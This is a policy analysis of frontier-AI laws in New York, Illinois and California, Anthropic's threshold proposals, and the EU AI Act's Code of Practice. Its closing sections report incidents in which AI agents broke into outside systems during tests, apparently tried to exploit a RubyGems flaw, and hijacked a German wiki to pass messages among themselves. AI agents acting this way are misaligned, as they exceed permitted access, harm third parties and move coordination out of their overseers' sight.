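The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as legislators passed it in June 2025, counted a model as a frontier model if it used more than 10^26 FLOP at a computing cost above $100 million. It also counted a model made from such a model by distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs, if the computing cost was above $5 million. The duties applied only to a "large developer", defined as one that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on computing for frontier models.

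The $100 million total made no difference to companies that trained their models from scratch, since a single frontier model already cost that much. It did matter for companies that distilled models. A start-up that spent $6 million distilling a leading model would have made a frontier model, but it would have had to make 17 such models at that price to become a large developer.

The AI Alliance, a group that IBM and Meta founded to promote open AI development, campaigned against the bill. It pointed out that the bill covered distilled models, and it predicted a chilling effect on open source, including for start-ups and researchers. The bill would have put no duties on most start-ups, so any harm to them would have had to come indirectly, through large companies releasing fewer open models, as in the dispute over SB 1047. That was possible because the bill would have banned large developers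 from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

In December 2025 Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the whole text of the RAISE Act. Lapowsky's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* and Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) both reported that the substitute was California's SB 53 with minimal changes. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), legislators won back a few provisions, including a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, where California allows 15 days, and a new state office to oversee AI developers. Hochul signed the bill on 19 December and the agreed rewrite the following March. The law takes effect in January 2027.

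| | RAISE as passed, June 2025 | RAISE as amended, March 2026 | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | Over 10^26 FLOP and $100 million, or distilled from one for over $5 million | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over 10^26 FLOP |
| Who has the full duties | Developers that spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue |
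| Duties for smaller frontier developers | None | Basic report, incident reports | Basic report, incident reports, whistleblower protection |
| Ban on releasing an unreasonably risky model | Yes | No | No |
| Independent audit | No | No | Yearly from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Route Fifty reported that the sponsors had wanted a test based on computing cost because many AI developers raise millions or billions from investors but have little or no revenue. The revenue test therefore exempts well-funded newcomers from the full duties, which is the opposite of pulling up the ladder. Route Fifty also reported that a cost test would have covered developers in countries such as China, where companies tend to have lower revenue. That is less certain, because a Chinese company would still have needed a frontier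 model and $100 million in computing costs. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run for its 2024 model V3 at $5.6 million.

The other changes weakened the bill, mostly by lightening the duties of the largest companies. They removed the ban on risky releases and cut the maximum penalties by 90%. Andrew Gounardes, the bill's sponsor in the state senate, said in a press release that it had become law "despite millions in lobbying by Big Tech firms" (New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025)). He had an interest in presenting the result as a win against the odds, but the direction of the changes supports his account. Only the change in scope also helped smaller rivals.

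In one respect, the amended version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* covers smaller developers than the original did. It requires every developer above 10^26 FLOP to publish a basic report and disclose incidents, regardless of how much it spent. It exempts universities doing academic research, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that companies that only use, host or build on other developers' models are not frontier developers.

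Large frontier developers must also file a disclosure statement every two years and pay a share of the new office's costs. They may not develop or operate a frontier model in New York without a current statement. This requirement resembles a licence, except that the act does not require the office to judge whether a model is safe before the developer proceeds. The size of the fee may matter more to a challenger. Under the act, the department will divide the costs "in pro rata shares", but the measure is not specified. If the office cost $8 million a year and eight developers split it equally, a company with $500 million in revenue would pay $1 million, the same as Google. If the department divided the costs in proportion to revenue, that company would pay almost nothing.

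### Illinois and the yearly audit

Illinois's SB 315 uses the same compute and revenue thresholds as the New York and California laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws together create a de facto national standard, because developers of the most advanced models will operate in all three states. The overlap keeps down the cost of complying with each additional law. A company that has already written a framework for California can mostly reuse it, although it will have to file separately in New York and Illinois and pay both states' fees.

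The main addition in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is an annual audit. From 1 January 2028, every large frontier developer must hire an independent third party each year to check whether it has followed the act's rules on frameworks and disclosure. Auditors must have technical expertise in frontier safety and no financial interest in the developer. They may see unredacted documents, though the developer can make them read these on its premises and limit note-taking. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

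The auditor mainly checks whether the developer did what it promised in its framework, and must also assess the developer's internal controls. The act doesn't require the auditor to judge whether the framework was strict enough, so a weak framework can pass. The developer also chooses and pays its auditor. The act forbids tying the payment to the result, but an auditor who wants to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient.

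According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, the Illinois Senate passed the bill by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, and the Republican leaders of both chambers joined Democrats as sponsors. Votes and sponsorships do not show which companies wanted the audit clause. But in June 2026, weeks after the vote, Anthropic (2026) proposed in its *Advanced AI Framework* that governments require independent evaluation within six months of a law's enactment. The proposal goes further than the Illinois audit because the evaluator would publish its own view of the developer's risk assessment, and the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random so that companies could not choose a lenient one.

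An audit is a fixed cost, but Illinois requires it only of companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so a $5 million audit would take less than 1% of a company's revenue. Auditors will probably charge more to companies with many models, which would narrow the gap between large and mid-sized developers in the share of revenue they spend on audits. The first companies audited may pay high prices because few auditors yet have the expertise the law requires.

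Another Illinois bill, SB 3444, would shield some developers from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided they had published a safety protocol and met the bill's other conditions. Only developers of models above 10^26 FLOP or $100 million in computing costs would qualify, so a small developer whose model caused the same harm would not be protected. A high threshold in a law of this kind favours incumbents, which gives critics worried about pulling up the ladder more reason to scrutinise it than a disclosure rule.

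### What a compute line measures

Training compute has two practical advantages as a legal test. A developer can estimate it before training begins, and outsiders can often work it out from published facts. For the main phase of training, in which a model learns from a large body of text, the usual estimate is

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens.

Parameters are the numbers a model learns, and tokens are the fragments of text it processes. The 6 stands for roughly two operations per parameter to process a token and four to learn from it. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for any one token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its training therefore took about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about a third of 10^25 and a thirtieth of 10^26.

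Compute is only a stand-in for capability, however, and the amount needed for a given capability falls over time, partly because methods improve. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months. If that continues, a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today will need about 1.25 × 10^25 in two years. A fixed threshold of 10^26 would then cover the first developer to reach that capability but miss one that reached it two years later.

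As hardware gets cheaper, models can fall below a cost threshold like the one in SB 1047. DeepSeek used 2.8 million chip-hours for V3 and valued them at $2 each. At the same efficiency, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $170 million. If the price of a chip-hour halved, the cost would drop below the $100 million threshold in New York's original bill. The model would still be a frontier model under the amended act, which has no cost test, so its developer would have to file the basic report.

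Reinforcement learning creates a different problem for compute thresholds. After the main training phase, developers now often train a model further by rewarding it for good answers, which can greatly improve its reasoning. The New York and Illinois laws count this compute, so a model that used 4 × 10^25 FLOP in its main phase and 7 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning exceeds the threshold. But a large improvement can require very little added compute. DeepSeek's R1 was much more capable than V3, the model it was built from, yet DeepSeek said the additional training cost about $294,000, or around 5% of what V3's final run cost.

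Developers can also use more compute when the model is in use, by having it reason for longer or try a problem many times. No state law counts this compute. When the ARC Prize Foundation tested an early version of OpenAI's o3 on its reasoning puzzles in December 2024, the model scored 75.7% at one setting and 87.5% at another that used 172 times as much compute. Its training compute was the same in both tests.

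Distillation breaks the link between compute and capability most directly, because a student model can acquire abilities that another developer paid to create. The compute count includes the student's training but not the teacher's. The $5 million clause in New York's first version was meant to close this gap, but the rewrite removed it. Such a clause is hard to write fairly because much of the public internet now contains AI-generated text. Almost every new model therefore learns a little from older ones, and its developer may not know how much.

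### Revenue, spending and rules for whole companies

A revenue threshold reflects a company's size, and so its ability to pay for compliance. Revenue is also easier to check than FLOP, because companies already keep accounts. But it has little to do with danger. The threshold also takes effect late, because all three state laws use the previous calendar year's revenue. A company whose annual revenue first passes $500 million in 2027 takes on the full duties in 2028.

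A revenue threshold also misses well-funded laboratories that sell nothing. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever started in 2024, had raised about $3 billion by the spring of 2025 without releasing a product. If it trained a model above 10^26 FLOP, it would have only the basic duties, and if it didn't release the model, only the incident rules might apply.

The laws count the revenue of a developer's affiliates, meaning companies that control it, that it controls, or that share an owner with it. This stops a conglomerate from avoiding the threshold by putting its AI work in a small subsidiary, but it also counts revenue unrelated to AI. Elon Musk's xAI earned much less than $500 million from AI when it took over the social network X in March 2025, and X's advertising alone put the combined company over that amount. A minority investment doesn't usually bring control,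 so a start-up can take billions from a technology giant and still count as small.

DeepSeek could cross the revenue threshold because of a good year on the Chinese stock market. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, also controls the hedge fund High-Flyer, so the fund's fees would probably count toward DeepSeek's revenue. A fund that manages $8 billion and takes a fifth of its profits as fees earns $640 million in a year when it gains 40%.

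A third kind of threshold is spending. In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan argued that regulators should attach duties to the company instead of the model. They call this entity-based regulation, and banks and insurers already work under something like it. They suggested annual spending on AI research and development as the trigger, with $1 billion as an illustration.

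Supporters of regulating AI companies based on their spending, instead of regulating each model, had good reasons. Much of the danger they worried about comes from what a company does before it releases anything, such as using a powerful model internally or failing to protect it from theft. Rules for each model also have to define when an updated model counts as a new one, which rules for companies don't. And companies can't easily escape a spending test by moving compute from one phase of training to another, because all of it costs money.

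A threshold based on AI research spending would exempt a company that spends $100 million a year and reaches last year's frontier, however dangerous that frontier was. Supporters can reply, as they can to Newsom's veto, that covering the leading companies gives the public some warning. The value of that warning depends on how long followers take to catch up and whether anyone uses the time. Companies would also argue about what counts as AI research. Xiaomi, which makes phones and cars, planned to spend about a quarter of its 30-billion-yuan research budget, or roughly $1 billion, on AI in 2025. Some of that presumably went on phone and car features that have nothing to do with large language models.

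### The lines Anthropic proposed

Anthropic has published two sets of thresholds. One is in *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (July 2025), which proposed covering only the largest developers, identified by some combination of compute, computing cost, test results, revenue and research spending. Its examples were revenue of about $100 million a year, or research or capital spending of about $1 billion. Anthropic invited start-ups to say where the thresholds should be set.

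The June 2026 framework is more exact. It would cover a developer that meets both of these conditions:

- it develops models that need more than 10^25 FLOP to train;
- it earns more than $500 million a year in revenue from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

Because the text requires both conditions, a start-up with no revenue is exempt even if it trains a model above 10^25 FLOP. A company that earns $600 million by reselling other developers' models is also exempt if it has never trained one itself. Both companies would be covered if either condition were enough.

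Between its two proposals, Anthropic moved away from ladder-pulling on revenue by raising the threshold from $100 million to $500 million and counting only AI revenue. Its compute threshold is a tenth of California's, New York's and Illinois's. That lower threshold deserves the most scrutiny from critics, because it reaches companies whose models are a generation behind the leaders'. However, the rules would apply to such a company only if it also had $500 million in AI revenue or a $1 billion research budget. It would then face stricter requirements than under the state laws, including a risk report every six months and a security programme for its whole development environment.

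The lower threshold also has a safety rationale. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP will soon be as capable as one that needed 10^26 a short time ago. Anthropic makes this point and suggests that governments may eventually need a threshold based on capabilities. It also proposes that a government agency review the criteria at least once a year. California's legislators had taken a similar power away from their Attorney General. A yearly review would give both incumbents and followers a regular occasion to lobby over the threshold.

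Anthropic's proposal also calls for official channels through which covered developers can report distillation attacks to the government and to one another. Incumbents would benefit commercially from stopping distillation, since it is one of the cheapest ways for a lagging developer to catch up. But a distilled copy may also lack the original's safeguards, and the proposal concerns unauthorised copying, which companies already forbid in their terms of service.

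### Who is covered

The table applies these thresholds to eleven developers. A question mark means the answer is based on an outside estimate or guesswork about private accounts. The compute figures are for models released between 2023 and 2025, and later models may have used more. Meta published its own figure. The figures for DeepSeek and Moonshot, the Chinese maker of the Kimi models, are calculated from the formula above and the companies' technical reports. Most of the others are outside estimates.

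| Developer | Training compute of a known model (FLOP) | Over 10^25 | Over 10^26 | Over $500 million revenue, with affiliates | Anthropic's June 2026 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Over 10^26? (GPT-4.5) | Yes | Yes? | Yes | Covered |
| Google | 5 × 10^25? (Gemini 1.0 Ultra) | Yes | Yes? | Yes | Covered |
| Anthropic | Under 10^26 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | Yes | Yes? | Yes | Covered |
| xAI | 5 × 10^26? (Grok 4) | Yes | Yes? | Yes | Covered |
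| Meta | 3.8 × 10^25 (Llama 3.1 405B) | Yes | Yes? | Yes | Covered |
| Alibaba | 1.5 × 10^25? (Qwen3-Max) | Yes? | No? | Yes | Covered? |
| Mistral | 2 × 10^25? (Mistral Large 2) | Yes? | No? | No? | Exempt? |
| DeepSeek | 3.3 × 10^24 (V3) | No | No | Unclear | Exempt |
| Moonshot | 3 × 10^24 (Kimi K2) | No | No | No? | Exempt |
| Xiaomi | 2 × 10^24? (MiMo-V2-Flash) | No? | No? | Yes | Exempt? |
| Safe Superintelligence | None published | Unknown | Unknown | No | Unknown |

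The three state laws impose their full duties only on developers that pass both 10^26 FLOP of compute and $500 million in revenue. Five of the eleven developers probably do, and all five are American. The "Yes?" entries for Google, Anthropic and Meta assume that their newer models are much larger than the ones with public compute figures. Anthropic has published a compliance framework for SB 53, which suggests that it considers itself covered.

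The compute threshold exempts the Chinese developers, so lowering or removing the revenue threshold would have made no difference to Alibaba, Xiaomi, DeepSeek or Moonshot. Alibaba and Xiaomi have very large revenue and are exempt only because of compute. DeepSeek and Moonshot would have needed about thirty times as much compute as they used for V3 and Kimi K2 to reach 10^26, so even a large error in the estimates would not put those models over the threshold. By contrast, the revenue threshold guarantees the start-up Safe Superintelligence an exemption from the full duties.

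Anthropic's test would probably add only Alibaba to the five. Mistral, the French developer, seems to pass 10^25 FLOP, but in 2025 its revenue was below $500 million and its research budget was probably below $1 billion. Its revenue has been growing fast, so it may be the first independent challenger to cross the threshold. The test is a poor way to hold back small rivals. It is more useful against a company like Alibaba, although an American state would have trouble enforcing duties on a foreign developer whose model anyone can download.

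### Cliffs, crowding below the line, and future growth

Under the state laws, a small developer that crosses 10^26 FLOP owes only a short report and incident notices. Duties increase more sharply at $500 million in revenue. In Illinois, the audit duty can begin 90 days after a company first qualifies, so a company that passed $500 million in 2028 would need to be ready to hire an auditor by about April 2029.

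Firms sometimes stay small to avoid a rule. The standard example is France, where many labour duties begin at 50 employees. The economists Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen found far more French manufacturing firms with 49 employees than with 50. Nobody has documented an AI developer holding down its revenue or compute to avoid a frontier law, but the laws are so new that this proves little.

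A revenue threshold probably gives companies little incentive to stay below it. Suppose investors value a young AI company at 20 times its annual revenue. Giving up $50 million in annual sales to stay below the line would save the company perhaps $10 million a year in compliance costs but reduce its value by $1 billion. A company that triples its revenue every year would also pass through the range near $500 million in a few months.

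Compute is easier to adjust than revenue. A developer at 9 × 10^25 FLOP could stop training early, or spend the next $10 million on inference, which no law counts. The data would not show why. Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, but the likely reason was that reinforcement learning had become a better use of its chips. GPT-5 also came out in August 2025, before Newsom signed SB 53. Anyone looking for models clustered just below 10^26 FLOP will have to separate the effect of the threshold from ordinary changes in how companies train models.

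More developers will cross the compute thresholds as budgets grow. In a 2025 forecast, Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning gave 90% intervals of 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP and 45 to 148 above 10^26 by the end of 2028. They also found that if a law covered only models within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, the number of new models that qualify would stay steady at about 14 to 16 a year.

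A compute threshold that rises with the frontier would exempt small developers as long as they trailed the leaders by enough. But it would be worse for safety, because a model that was dangerous at the frontier is still dangerous after a bigger one appears. With a fixed threshold of 10^26, the state laws will slowly cover more of the developers behind the leaders, while the $500 million revenue test keeps the smaller ones out of the heavier duties. However, the developers that benefit most from falling training costs can reach dangerous capabilities without crossing either threshold. Lowering the compute threshold further would only delay this problem unless the threshold kept falling as fast as training costs.

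## The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

The three state laws apply in full to perhaps five companies. The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, covers more, because its lighter duties apply to every company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the European market. The Act uses "general-purpose" for a model that can do many distinct tasks and that other companies can build into their products. These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, eight weeks before Newsom signed SB 53.

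Article 53 of the Act applies to every provider, meaning a company that develops a general-purpose AI model and puts it on the market. Providers must keep technical documentation, tell companies that build on their models what the models can and cannot do, adopt a policy for obeying EU copyright law, and publish a summary of their training data. Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk, the Act's label for the most capable models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP belongs in this category. These providers must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, protect the models from theft, and test them, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour.

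Article 55 is only a few sentences long and does not specify which tests would be enough. The European Commission published a Code of Practice on 10 July 2025 to fill in the detail. According to the Commission, the Code's chapters on transparency and copyright help providers comply with Article 53, and its chapter on safety and security is relevant only to the few companies subject to Article 55.

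Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies must obey the Act whether or not they sign. According to AI Data & Analytics Network's *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance in other ways. TechInformed adds that a company that refuses to sign must show how else it meets its obligations. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, judges whether it has done so. The Commission can also count a company's commitments under the Code in its favour when setting a fine.

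### What the safety chapter requires

The final text of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) contains ten commitments. A signatory writes a framework that explains how it will judge and reduce risk. Before releasing a model, it identifies and analyses the risks, compares them with limits it has set in advance, and adds safeguards if they are too high. Every signatory must consider four dangers: help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control, cyberattacks, and large-scale manipulation of people. It must usually bring in independent evaluators, and it sends the AI Office a report on each model.

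Signatories set their own limits, as companies do under SB 53, but they send their frameworks to a regulator that can question them. The public may see only a summary. The Code does not require a company to wait for permission before releasing a model.

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Commitment 9 of the Code replaces that phrase with deadlines, which run from the day the provider learns that its model was involved.

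| What the model's involvement led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

Suppose a criminal uses a provider's model to break into a hospital network and copy patient records, and the provider learns of this on 1 March. Its first report is due by 6 March, or by 3 March if the attack also irreversibly disrupted the hospital's operations. After reporting on 6 March, the provider must update the AI Office at least every four weeks, so by 3 April and again by 1 May. If it resolves the incident on 1 May, its final report is due by 30 June. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting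 Government Notifications* (2025) lists what the reports must contain, including the harm, the chain of events, the model's role, the corrective steps and the root cause.

Even a company with no incidents to report has to watch the press, research papers and incident databases for signs that its models caused harm, and give users and other developers a way to report harm to it. This work is a fixed compliance cost, roughly the same for small and large providers, though probably modest.

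### The drafting and the charge of privileged access

Thirteen experts appointed by the Commission began drafting the code in September 2024. Among them were the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake, and Markus Anderljung, whose 2023 paper on licensing frontier models appears earlier. Nearly 1,000 people from companies, campaign groups and universities could comment. The experts published three drafts by March 2025 and were due to finish on 2 May. The final text came out on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties began (Jackson 2025, *Europe's General-Purpose AI Rulebook*).

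In April 2025 two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, accused large technology companies of using better access to weaken the Code. Drawing on interviews and lobbying papers, the groups found that these companies "enjoyed structural advantages" (Euronews, 2025). The extra access is hard to dispute, since the drafters' introduction to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* mentions workshops for providers alongside the survey and the meetings open to everyone else. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reports that the groups also complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions, that consultancies helping the Commission with the Code had conflicts of interest.

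It is harder to tell whether the access changed the text. Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper that Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes. The third draft moved large-scale illegal discrimination from the risks that every provider had to assess to a list of optional ones. ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025) reported that, in the month the third draft appeared, a group of members of the European Parliament wrote to the Commission that the drafts were narrowing the law they had passed. The American government's mission to the EU had also sent a letter against the Code, so Meta was not the only source of pressure.

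The final text was stricter in places. Freshfields' *The final General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* notes that the copyright chapter replaced promises of "best efforts" with unqualified commitments. The safety chapter again requires signatories to look for risks to fundamental rights, besides the four dangers they must all assess.

The dispute over access continued to the end. In June 2025, Nemitz and Oueslati objected in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission was giving a few leading American companies privileged access in the final weeks. In July, a group of MEPs complained that most providers had reportedly seen the whole final draft, while Parliament had not been consulted on significant changes (IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*). Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics*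 (2025) reports that some praised the process as inclusive, while others found it too fast and too technical for outsiders to follow. A fast, technical process gives an advantage to companies with policy teams in Brussels, even if officials give them no special treatment.

By Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, the evidence of intent is good, because Meta wrote down what it wanted. The evidence that lobbying caused the changes to the code is weaker. The evidence also points to a weakening of the rules rather than ladder-pulling, since lighter duties on risk assessment also help European companies trying to catch up.

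### The opposite charge, from European companies

On 3 July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, the chip-machine maker ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission to postpone key parts of the AI Act for two years. They argued that unclear and overlapping rules threatened both Europe's AI developers and the industries that wanted to use AI. The Commission refused, and the duties for general-purpose models took effect on schedule.

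The letter is only partial evidence about the Code, because most signatories were airlines, banks and manufacturers that buy AI, and the Act's separate rules for high-risk uses mattered more to them. But their complaint about clarity was fair. The Code was more than two months late, and a start-up without its own lawyers would have found it hard to study three chapters in three weeks.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association, one of the trade groups that opposed SB 53, also called the final Code too prescriptive and said it put a heavier burden on signatories than on other companies. The Commission, by contrast, claims that signing makes compliance easier. Both could be true for different companies, since a developer that already had its own way of complying might find following the Code more work.

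### Who signed and who refused

Euronews (2025) counted 26 companies among the first to sign, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and the German developer Aleph Alpha. Anthropic also signed, but no Chinese developer did.

Anthropic said it signed the Code because it supported transparency, safety and accountability, which the company had long favoured. OpenAI presented its signature as a matter of continuity and trust while the new rules took effect. Google signed but warned that the Act and the Code could slow AI development in Europe, especially where they departed from existing copyright law, delayed approvals or exposed trade secrets.

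xAI signed only the safety chapter and called other parts of the Code overreach, with particular criticism for the copyright rules. It therefore has to prove in its own way that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. For xAI, at least, the safety commitments were the acceptable part.

Meta refused to sign any part of the Code, though it remained subject to the AI Act. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created "legal uncertainties" and contained measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Kroet, 2025). He also repeated the concerns of the European companies that had asked for a delay.

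Mistral would be the obvious victim if American incumbents had designed the Code to shut out Europeans, yet a week after asking for a delay, it announced that it would sign. Its signature is limited evidence against the charge, because the Act bound Mistral either way. It was choosing between two ways of complying and presumably took the cheaper one. Mistral also sells to European governments and large companies, which may prefer a supplier that has signed. Its letter asking for a delay is better evidence of what it thought of the duties themselves.

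Meta's refusal to sign the Code counts against the charge of pulling up the ladder. A company that expected the Code to hurt its rivals more than itself would have had good reason to sign, and Meta could easily have afforded to comply. However, Meta had more to fear from the rules than some competitors, because it released its best models openly and authors were suing it over its training data. Refusing is also easier for a large company, which can pay lawyers to work out another way to comply and defend it to the AI Office. A developer with 50 employees benefits more from a ready-made list of steps.

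Many of the signatories are tiny. An April 2026 copy of the European Commission's list has 28 full signatories, including firms such as Lawise, Open Hippo and Virtuo Turing alongside Google and Microsoft. The tiny firms' signatures are no evidence about the safety chapter, which almost certainly does not apply to them. Several of the smallest were missing from the list by September.

### Relief for small firms and open models

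The Act exempts developers of open-source models from some of the paperwork. If a provider publishes a model's parameters under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model, it need not write the technical documentation or the information for companies that build on the model. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, as the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) explains.

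This makes the 10^25 line a steep step for open developers. A company that openly releases a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP owes two documents. At 1.1 × 10^25 it owes the full set of duties, including tests, incident reports and security, unless it persuades the Commission that its model does not pose systemic risk. No revenue threshold softens the change, unlike in California, New York and Illinois. A small company with an expensive model therefore has more to do in Europe than under any of the state laws. (A company that fine-tunes another developer's model can become a provider too, if it changes the model enough.)

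The Code makes some allowances for companies behind the leaders. Small and medium enterprises, which the EU usually defines as having fewer than 250 employees, can comply in a simplified way, as can somewhat larger firms known as small mid-caps. Mistral was outgrowing the smaller category when it signed. Other allowances depend on the model rather than the company. A signatory can skip the security commitment if its model is less capable than one that anybody can already download, since thieves would gain little by stealing it. It can also do less testing if it shows that its model is at least as safe as one that has already passed a full assessment.

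That last provision resembles the exemption that California legislators deleted from SB 1047, and it has a similar limitation. To use it, a company must know the reference model well. Companies usually know their own earlier models well enough, which helps incumbents with many past releases. A newcomer would need an assessed model whose weights and other details were public.

Most cost estimates for the AI Act concern other duties. The Commission's 2021 impact assessment estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk AI system worth €170,000, but that estimate did not cover frontier models. As a rough illustration, suppose the safety chapter required 20 extra employees at €200,000 each and €2 million of outside testing a year. The total of €6 million would be 2% of revenue for a company that earned €300 million, and less than 0.01% for Google. The extra cost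 would be smaller for companies that already did most of this work voluntarily.

The maximum fine can also be a larger share of revenue for smaller companies. For a provider of a general-purpose model, it is 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% applies only above €500 million in revenue, so a company with €100 million faces a maximum of €15 million, or 15% of its revenue. For most other offences under the Act, the maximum for small firms is the lower of the two figures, but the article on general-purpose models has no such rule.

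### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission could not enforce these duties during their first year. Its powers began on 2 August 2026 for newer models, and models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The Commission can now demand documents, test models itself, impose fines, and require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model in Europe. The Next Web reported that the unit with these powers had 36 people.

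The AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the 29th. In one set, the office asked developers of the most advanced models how they secured them, worked with outside evaluators, and monitored use after release. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor joined informal talks with the office. Some of these were Chinese, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Enforcement has therefore reached followers as well as leaders, though most of the followers were asked about the training-data summary, which every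 provider must publish.

The AI Office's requests were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq describes them as legally binding, but says that under the rules for AI systems, a company may ignore a simple request. It risks a fine only if it answers with false or misleading information. The Act also allows fines for model providers that fail to answer.

OpenAI and Anthropic attracted the closest attention after their agents broke into other organisations' systems during tests. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Euronews report that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily and that the AI Office judged them insufficient. In early November the office sent both companies further questions about how many incidents had occurred and which had taken place in Europe. Press reports had called this an investigation since October, but Henna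 Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said requests for information were a first step and investigations could follow (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). By early December the Commission had announced no fine and no order to restrict a model.

ZDFheute's *Sorge vor Künstlicher Intelligenz* reported in October that a full enforcement procedure usually takes months or years and that Brussels was not considering a ban. It put the largest possible fine for OpenAI at a little under €400 million, based on the company's 2025 revenue. An EU official told the news agency AFP that Europe's dependence on the United States affected enforcement. If so, American incumbents may benefit from weaker enforcement without any change to the text of the law, while European developers would not.

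### Which incidents must a company report?

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face intrusion to the AI Office but did not file a formal report about an episode in May. Independent researchers say that in that episode its agents tried to exploit a security flaw in RubyGems, an online software library. OpenAI says the agents used the site for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim. Euractiv inferred in *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that the company might be interpreting its reporting duty narrowly, and added that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report.

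In a third case, OpenAI's agents took over a disused German-language wiki for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts there, mostly to pass messages to one another. Euractiv wrote on 18 September that the company had not reported this, but a Commission spokesperson had already confirmed on 7 September that a report had arrived, according to CNA's *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says*. The confirmation is the better evidence, but the spokesperson would not give the date of the report, so outsiders cannot tell whether it came without undue delay.

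The wiki case exposes a gap in the EU's reporting rules. The Act defines a serious incident by its harm, such as a death, damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure, and the Code adds cybersecurity breaches. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that nothing was stolen and nobody demonstrated measurable harm, so no deadline clearly applied. California's law, by contrast, can cover a model that deceives its developer without hurting anyone. The Commission's September 2025 draft guidance on serious incidents did not fill the gap, because it was written for high-risk systems and expressly left out the duty in Article 55 (European Commission, 2025).

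Lawyers also disagree about whether the Act applies to a model that is still in testing. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI said that the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion was internal and had never been released. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that the Act works like a product law, built around the moment of sale. The Commission told Soares that the duties last from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. A Commission official later gave the press a narrower version, saying that the office will not apply the rules during testing but that they take effect if a model escapes and affects the EU market (Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*).

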